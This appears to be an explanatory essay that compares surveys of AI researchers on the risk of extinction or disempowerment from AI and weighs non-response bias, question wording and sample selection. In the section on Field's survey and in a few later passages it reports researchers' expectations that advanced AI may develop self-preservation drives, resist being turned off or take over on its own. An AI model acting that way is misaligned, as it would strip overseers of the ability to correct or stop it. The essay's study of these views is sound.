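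Even at the bottom of that range, half of the 2,778 respondents, or 1,389 people who had recently published at a leading venue, gave the risk at least a 5% chance. The claim that no serious AI researcher worries about this is therefore wrong, whatever the 85% who didn't respond think.

The extremes are hard to believe because they would require researchers' opinions to determine almost entirely who replied. Suppose worried researchers (those who put the risk at 5% or more) were *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. If half of the answers came from worried researchers, their true share of those surveyed would be 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). That share would be a third if *k* were 2. It would be a tenth only if *k* were 9, which means that 75% of the worried researchers answered and only about 8% of the others did.

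The survey's completion rates were too high for the results to have been skewed by sceptics quitting when they saw the questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace explains in the FAQ that even if the people who quit or skipped the extinction question were exactly the least worried ones, the median would still be 5%.

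Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. That leaves about 15,200 who never opened it, roughly 97% of those who didn't respond. The questions can't have put these people off unless they recognised the survey from its invitation. Some probably did, since earlier waves got a lot of publicity. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

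The team looked up demographic information for 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, and found some differences between the groups. People in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

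Most of these gaps matter little, because the underrepresented groups gave similar answers to everyone else. The median for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Among researchers with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so more answers from them would have raised the overall figures. These comparisons can't detect bias within a group. If worried professors are more likely to reply than unworried ones, the survey will overstate professors' concern even if it includes the right number of them.

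The **answers of people who had barely considered the subject** are better evidence on that point. Grace's team asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest options were "very little" (for example, not remembering having thought about it) and "a little" (for people who had discussed it a few times). People who chose one of these gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as all respondents. They are unlikely to have filled in the survey because they were afraid of AI. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", so committed activists can't have been a large part of the sample.

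This doesn't deal with the people who have thought about the risk, decided it is nonsense and refuse to help anyone study it. When Grace gave those who declined the 2024 survey a way to say why, only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. She guesses that this opinion might account for about a tenth of refusals, and doubts that it is even that many. If it is a tenth, all of these people put the risk below 5%, and the rest of the majority who didn't answer resemble those who did, the share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

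The true share could still be well below half, because worried people could have been twice as likely to reply without any of these checks clearly detecting it. But a share near 7.5%, or even 10%, looks very unlikely.

The survey's response rate alone is a poor reason to dismiss it. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that a rate of about 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited. However, a survey with a normal response rate can still produce biased results.

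Even if everyone surveyed responded, there would still be selection in who becomes an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this type may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who doubt that AI will achieve much tend not to go into the field. That could make the forecast dates too early. The effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess, because someone who expects AI to be powerful may also expect it to be very beneficial.

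### Objections from researchers on the invitation list

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

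He is right that an answer that assumes such machines exist isn't a forecast of catastrophe, since people may never build them. But the three extinction questions don't include this assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Not every answer would have been alarming, either, since people who think the subject is silly could have cited a median of one in a million.

The complaint about perspective is stronger, because a question about extinction suggests that extinction is worth asking about. Grace's team reduced this problem somewhat by asking half of the respondents about eleven other scenarios, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. A better test is to ask researchers what worries them without suggesting any answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an open question in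 a survey of more than 4,000 researchers.

Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis, and wants funding for research that would assess each risk properly. The survey results support his doubt. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median, which is good evidence both that activists didn't produce that figure and that many of these people answered in a few seconds.

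In her FAQ reply, Grace concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and says that they often warrant urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem, which is close to what Dietterich asked for. She defends the survey more narrowly, as evidence against the common assumption that nobody who works in AI was worried. That assumption would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true, and rough guesses are enough to show that it isn't.

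Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do, or when. He also thought such vague ideas serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems, which is a version of the distraction argument.

A question about risk can be sensible without naming a mechanism. An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down without knowing whether the cause will be a candle or bad wiring, because it has records of thousands of fires. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so an estimate of their likelihood has to rest mostly on working through the possible causes, and a respondent who skips that step is guessing. The result is also hard to use, because a government told that the risk is 5% doesn't learn which danger to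 guard against.

The smokescreen charge is weaker, because in the same survey 86% of those asked said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality. Grace told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together", and that it was worth doing at least one survey to find out whether most researchers believe in the existential risk.

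Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that other busy people did the same and that the answers came disproportionately from junior researchers. Judging by the citation figures, she was probably right about who replied, but seniority made little difference to the answers. She also noted that the six venues didn't include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. The survey therefore doesn't measure what researchers in AI ethics think, and no statistical check can correct for that. They may well be less worried about extinction than the people the survey reached.

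### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. AI Impacts has received money from several backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding may have influenced the survey questions.

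Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has no need to please anybody. That isn't very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because the results suit the funders. She argues more convincingly that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then reintroduce bias to please the funders. She has also written an essay on the counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

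Goldman advised looking at experts' interests. Outsiders can also examine the survey itself, for example by quoting any wording they think is slanted, because the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the full questions and anonymised data.

### Does "5%" just mean "tiny"?

People who rarely work with small probabilities may say 5% when they mean something like "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". An experiment by Karger and colleagues makes this a serious worry. They gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". These graduates' answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

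Grace has several replies. A researcher who means 0.0001%, and feels that he ought to type a whole number, will type 0 or 1. It is hard to see how he gets to 5. The rest of the answers don't fit the theory either. If 5% means "tiny", what do all the people who said 10% or 50% mean? And if thinking about rare events made people drop their estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest ones. Their median was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. (People may also think about AI risk a lot *because* it worries them, so this last point is weaker than it looks.)

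The first two replies are convincing that most people who typed 5% probably did not mean one in a million. But the experiment also raises the possibility that people have no stable number in mind and that the format of the question supplies one. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to AI researchers, though they expect quantitative training to make it less severe. They could test this fairly easily by giving a random half of the next sample the "1 in X" version. Superforecasters, who work with small probabilities all the time, have given much lower figures than the surveyed researchers.

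### What else the respondents believed

A researcher who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may still be optimistic about AI overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of those respondents, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These beliefs are consistent, just as a patient can think an operation will probably cure him and still worry about a 5% chance that it will kill him.

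Of the respondents, 55% also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one was less likely than not. That trait, taking actions to gain power, is central to many arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

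Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. The team also described Stuart Russell's worry that advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. These views are fairly close to Etzioni's position in 2016.

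### Common misreadings

- **"5% of AI researchers expect extinction."** The 5% is the median respondent's probability, not a share of researchers. Hardly anyone who answers 5% *expects* extinction, since they think there is a 95% chance of avoiding it.
- **"AI researchers say there is a 5% chance of extinction."** They don't agree on any figure. In the general question 47% gave 10% or more, and the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace admits that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that some of the evidence suggests not much.
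- **"Half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe us out."** In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists. In 2023 the share was 38%. In both years it was a share of those who answered.
- **"Only a few hundred people answered the question about extinction."** About 650 people answered the version with the 100-year limit, because the team had randomly given the other versions to everyone else. Some 2,600 people answered one of the three.
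- **"Experts expect human-level AI in 2047."** They gave it a 50% chance by then, on the assumption that nothing badly disrupts science. Their colleagues, asked about occupations, said 2116.

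## The University College London survey and its open question

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered wrote about existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The 3% figure doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, because a researcher can give that estimate and still worry most about something else.

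### Who answered

The UCL team had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so it made one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers submitted to four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors in total. The team picked 99,516 of these authors at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment for taking part.

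- 7,595 people (7.6%) started the survey
- 5,318 people (5.3%) finished it
- 4,260 people (4.3%) made it into the analysis

The paper's official response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. The sample also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. It was therefore broader and less specialised than the AI Impacts sample, which included only people who had published at one of six leading venues.

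### What worried them most

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 replied to the open question. The team tried sorting the answers with software, which didn't help, and then sorted them by hand. One researcher drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. The team cut these to 51 and assigned each answer to up to three. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team reports no test of whether a second person working independently would have sorted the answers the same way.

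| Rank | Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 9–12 | Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| 13 | Power concentration | 3.9% |
| 14–15 | Inequality; "black box" systems | 3.8% each |
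| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

So about 126 people wrote about existential risk, and more people were worried about hype.

The rank of sixteenth depends heavily on how finely the coders divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under "safety" was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks, is approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12%, which would top the table. The true combined share could be as low as 4%, because one answer can count in several categories, and some of these people surely had milder problems in mind. But the coders also split up worries about how people use AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical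 use, they got nearly 25% of answers, well above any estimate for worries about powerful AI escaping control.

The "malicious use" category may also include some worries about catastrophe. Karanam notes that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant, so the category could cover anything from spam to engineered pandemics. One respondent said they were "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", only about how people deploy much stupider systems.

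Answers also varied with whether respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI seems to make some researchers more worried and others more eager.

### More optimistic than the public, with similar fears

Respondents were optimistic about AI overall. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks. Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril* reported that only 13% of the public saw more benefits.

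The researchers came from 92 countries and the members of the public only from the UK, and the two groups were surveyed a year apart, so small differences between their answers mean little. The gap over benefits is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in the UK gave broadly the same answers as those elsewhere.

The two groups agreed much more about harms. When they picked from a list of ways AI could make people's lives worse, both had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers were more likely than the public to choose disinformation (77% to 68%). The subtitle of the Santa Cruz Works article, "What Scientists Know That the Public Fears", suggests that experts know better than to share the public's fears, which is nearly the opposite of what the survey found. Many researchers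 make a similar mistake. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that they tend to blame the public's mistrust of AI on ignorance, a view called the "deficit model".

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The answers about disinformation show why the 3% is easy to misread. When researchers chose from a list of ways AI could do harm, 77% selected disinformation, but only 8.8% of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation. This doesn't mean the other 91% were unconcerned about it, because they had room for one main worry and wrote about something else. For the same reason, the 97% who didn't write about existential risk may still be concerned about it.

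A researcher can be almost certain that AI will fill the internet with misinformation and also see a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. She could consistently name misinformation as her main worry in the University College London survey and give extinction a 5% probability in the AI Impacts survey, and her answers would count toward both headline figures. If the two surveys reached similar researchers, many must think this way. Out of every 100, about 50 put the risk of extinction at 5% or more and about three name it as their main worry, so at least 47 of those 50 name something else.

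Taken literally, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, which makes it odd to worry more about misinformation. Perhaps researchers don't choose their worries by calculating expected deaths. A smoker may say his biggest worry is the rent, though he would agree that cigarettes are more likely to kill him. Or perhaps many of those who say 5% don't hold the belief very firmly, which would fit the finding that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median. Either way, the UCL result is some evidence that the typical researcher who grants a 5% risk doesn't spend much time worrying about it, but not that she would put the risk at zero.

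Here is what the two surveys can support:

| Public claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Extinction is AI researchers' biggest worry" | The UCL survey contradicts it |
| "Most AI researchers have bigger worries than extinction" | The UCL survey supports it |
| "Most AI researchers aren't worried about extinction" | Neither survey shows this |
| "Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously" | AI Impacts supports it, if a 5% chance counts as serious; the UCL question can't settle it |

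Only the third claim has spread. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) dropped the word "most" from "most worried", which changes the meaning of the result. The full title of Karanam's article also overstates the result, answering the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat with "Our survey suggests not". Her text is more careful. She writes that 3% were "most worried" about existential risk, that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

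O'Donovan and colleagues also go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

### The case against asking for probabilities

The UCL team chose an open question because it objects to surveys like AI Impacts', which ask researchers for the probability of extinction. The team argues that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. It also objects that the danger is chosen in advance, so a person whose main fear is corporate power can't say so, and that the resulting numbers hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.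 They would rather ask scientists to reflect on their own field.

The point about privileged access is good, and Grace largely concedes it. But she argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already relies on some view of the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. A ranking of worries doesn't replace those guesses, because a minister might learn from it that researchers worry more about jobs than about extinction, but not how likely they think either one is.

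The complaint about masking diversity is weaker. A median hides disagreement, but the individual probabilities show it, since some researchers answer 0% and others more than 50%. An open question about "one thing" also hides differences, because it leaves out each person's second worry and doesn't measure how strong the first one is. O’Donovan and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, a finding that asking each person for a single worry could not have produced.

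### Grace's criticisms of the UCL survey

Grace (2025) thinks the UCL survey's methods were worse than her own in most ways that matter. She says the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for hers. She also says the team seems to have made no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, wasn't transparent about whom it chose to survey, and apparently threw out 20% of completed surveys.

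Her comparison of response rates is a little unfair. The 4% includes only the responses that the UCL team analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered any question. If we count the people who reached the end of each survey, the rates are about 5% and 14%, which is still a large difference in her favour.

Grace wrote five months before O'Donovan and colleagues published their full paper. The paper responds to her directly only in a footnote, which calls her FAQ "interesting", but it does answer two of the other points. It describes how the team built its list and gives the consent rule that seems to explain the missing fifth. It doesn't explain why about a thousand people would finish a survey without consenting to it.

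The criticism about non-response bias stands. The team offered no payment and reports no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. It says its response rate was in line with the 8% that Bao and colleagues got, and concedes that people who choose to answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were only a third as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 10% instead of 3%, which is still a small minority. The bias would have to be enormous for extinction to be the field's main worry. Grace doesn't seem to think it is, either. In the same FAQ, she says that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than human extinction.

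A bigger problem now is the survey's age. Tech Brew pointed out in 2025 that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2024, 29% of respondents agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40% disagreed. These figures aren't comparable with the majority for slowing or stopping that Sandle reported in 2026, because someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow down. But it would be rash to assume that the 3% figure hasn't changed.

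### What the AAAI survey says about scaling

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni polled in 2016. They praise it for asking researchers about issues in their field that they felt the public debate represented poorly. Its best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training similar systems with more data and computing power.

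In the AAAI survey, "unlikely" is also a forecast, because it expresses a probability in words. The survey therefore did some of what the UCL team dislikes in AI Impacts' work. Its subject was better, though, because whether a method will keep working is much closer to what AI researchers know than whether humanity will survive.

The 76% concerns only one route to AGI, though people sometimes take it as a reason not to worry. Researchers may find another route, and many seem to expect that they will. If the AAAI members resembled the UCL respondents, 51% of whom called AGI inevitable, then at least 27% held both views (76 + 51 − 100). "Current approaches" also change from year to year, so a respondent could be right about the methods in use at the time and still be surprised by what slightly different ones achieve.

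The figure also doesn't measure how dangerous AGI would be if someone built it. Etzioni's poll has the same gap, though it concerned a date rather than a method.

The AAAI survey came closer to the subject of risk with a question about priorities. Of the respondents, 77% put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That majority clearly opposed racing to AGI, but respondents didn't have to say what level of risk is acceptable. Someone who fears extinction could pick that option as easily as someone who fears biased hiring software.

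## How answers vary with who is asked and what they have read

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI researchers what they believed about catastrophic risk and how much they knew about the research on it. He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was doing the study.

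The best-known result is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the figure in Field's summary; his table has 77%). The statement is fairly easy to agree with, since it doesn't specify how big or how likely the catastrophe is. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). The two answers are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about it.

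### Tools and agents

Field had respondents rate nine statements and looked at which answers went together. He describes two worldviews.

In the first view, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Field defined this as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

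In the second view, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were also more likely to think researchers should be concerned.

These beliefs are consistent, since anyone who is sure that the off switch will work has much less reason to fear AI. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly", and another named the idea that AI will end up destroying humans.

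But the evidence for two distinct camps is thin. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Correlations also can't show that people come in two types. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though most people are somewhere in the middle on both.

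### Does reading about the risk make people worry?

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from safety research. In his summary, he mistakenly reports that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well. So at least 37% had heard of it. Some people also know the idea without the name, as 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

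People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, more than from disagreeing with it. Alternatively, people who are already worried may seek out reading about the risk. Hardly anyone comes across one of Field's four terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", by accident. It is the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

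Occupation could also explain the link. Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. The sample included very few of them. Field's average ratings for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements.

Could seven people produce a correlation of −0.23? Suppose knowledge and concern were unrelated within each group, and safety researchers simply differed from everyone else on both. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

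*p*(1 − *p*) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in agreement) ÷ (spread of familiarity × spread of agreement),

where *p* is the share of safety researchers, about 0.08, and "spread" means standard deviation. From Field's figures, the gap in agreement that risks are overstated is about −1.7 points on a five-point scale, with a spread of 1.2. He doesn't give matching numbers for familiarity, but a gap of 2.4 points and a spread of 1.4 would fit the shares he reports. The formula then gives −0.18. So seven people could account for most of the correlation, even if reading had no effect on anybody.

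Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore attribute concern to ignorance of machine learning as fairly as others could attribute scepticism to ignorance of safety research, but neither inference is safe.

Field tested the effect of reading directly in a small experiment. He randomly assigned each person a short text and had them rate the same statements before and after reading it. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text was a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction. Random assignment kept people who were already worried from choosing the warnings. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to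 rule out chance.

This is weak evidence against the view that knowledge raises concern, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A much better test would be to offer a full course on AI safety to a random half of applicants and survey both halves a year later.

Some readers understood the argument they were given and rejected it. One objected to a text's extrapolation from past trends, writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." That reader may be wrong, but more reading is unlikely to change their mind.

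The best guess from this evidence is that worried people read more about AI risk and that some of them go on to work on it professionally. Reading may also make people more worried, but Field's data can't show by how much.

### People who work on the risk

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked people due to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

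The main reason is surely selection. People who put the risk at 0.1% rarely devote their careers to it, and nobody invites them to this kind of meeting. A poll of priests would find a high level of belief in God for much the same reason. Priests have also read far more theology than most people, so you couldn't tell from the poll whether the reading or the belief came first.

Belonging to a community can also push answers up. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers an earlier poll of people working on AI safety, and one commenter on it found the estimates surprisingly high. The suggested explanations were that people with high estimates were over-represented, that a forum discussion had anchored some respondents, and that respondents knew the survey's author thought the risk was high.

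Part of the gap between 25% and 5% also comes from wording. The summit question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilisation would count, and one respondent said most of their probability came from disasters of that type. The AI Impacts question was only about AI. It also asked about disempowerment as severe as extinction, while the summit question asked about "permanent human disempowerment" of any kind. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% figure is therefore not safety leaders' estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

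They weren't mainly asking for more work on rogue AI, either. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On AI systems taking over by themselves, they leaned slightly towards spending less than the field does now. (Some had already read memos for the meeting that argued for the first of these priorities.)

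These people's agreement that the risk is substantial is weak evidence, because people who disagreed would mostly not have been there. That selection doesn't make the 25% wrong, and these people have probably thought about the question for longer than anyone else polled.

### What 272 experts meant by a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a more varied group about a much nearer future. They ran a Delphi study, a method for drawing out expert judgement in several rounds:

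1. Each expert rates the risks anonymously and gives reasons.
2. The experts see one another's ratings and reasons.
3. They rate the risks again, changing their answers if they want to.

The anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to whoever is most famous. The repeated rounds help remove disagreements that arose because experts read a definition differently. They also make the experts' answers less independent, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

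For the study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Even in a scenario with practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

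Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe broadly, so these numbers are less alarming than they first look beside those in the AI Impacts survey. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could pass it without killing anyone.

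Under that broad definition, if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks aren't independent, and some overlap by design. For example, an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". So the overall chance implied by the panel's answers could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest risk. Either way, this is a forecast of very costly trouble by 2030, and it can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

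Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averages of what the panel believes, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages. The five risks the panel rated most severe included competition between developers, the concentration of power and false information, so these experts weren't thinking only about machines that escape control.

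Surveys can also ask people to compare the risk with what they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's September survey of US national security professionals, found that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Few of them can have entered their profession because they feared AI, which makes the result more interesting than another poll of safety researchers. But someone with a very low tolerance for risk would give the same answer as someone who expects disaster. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

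### Company staff and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. They found that people who build the most advanced systems and people who study AI at universities differed in their views of what the technology can do. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up until it no longer needs people.

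Twenty of the 25 people named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The only two people who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were academics.

The 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject. They invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, they found seven by searching for papers on phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. This is a sensible way to find people with developed views, and the interviews are valuable for their reasoning.

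The two groups being compared are also small. Eleven participants worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics, including five PhD students and three professors. Not all the academics were relaxed, either. One professor predicted that once people become the bottleneck in AI research, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

If the gap is real, there are several possible reasons for it. Company staff see new models before anyone else does, so they may simply know more. This advantage could grow, because half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Selection is also likely, since someone who thinks AI will never do research is less likely to join a company that is trying to make it happen. Company staff often own shares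 too, and a belief in explosive growth makes those shares look better. (Academics who have built careers on older methods have their own reasons to hope that growth will be slow.)

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) uses the field's history to explain why academics avoid predictions. AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much, which gave the field a bad reputation during periods known as "AI winters", and academics responded by sticking to rigorous results. Conitzer saw the effect in 2017 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, where the guests were mostly tech workers, academics like him, and futurists. He was taken aback when a woman sat down beside him and opened the conversation by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen.

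Conitzer's account suggests that academics may stay silent about extinction because of professional norms. A researcher who has learned not to speculate will avoid such questions, or give a low number, even if she has no particular argument that the risk is low. This caution comes from a real record of failed forecasts, but those forecasts expected too much of AI. Conitzer points out that the recent surprises have mostly been methods that worked much better than people expected, and a habit learned from overestimating AI does little to prevent underestimating it.

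Conitzer thinks the old groups have partly dissolved. Academics are still "a bit more cautious", he writes, but it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others listed conditions in a spreadsheet, from better cybersecurity to ensuring the AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

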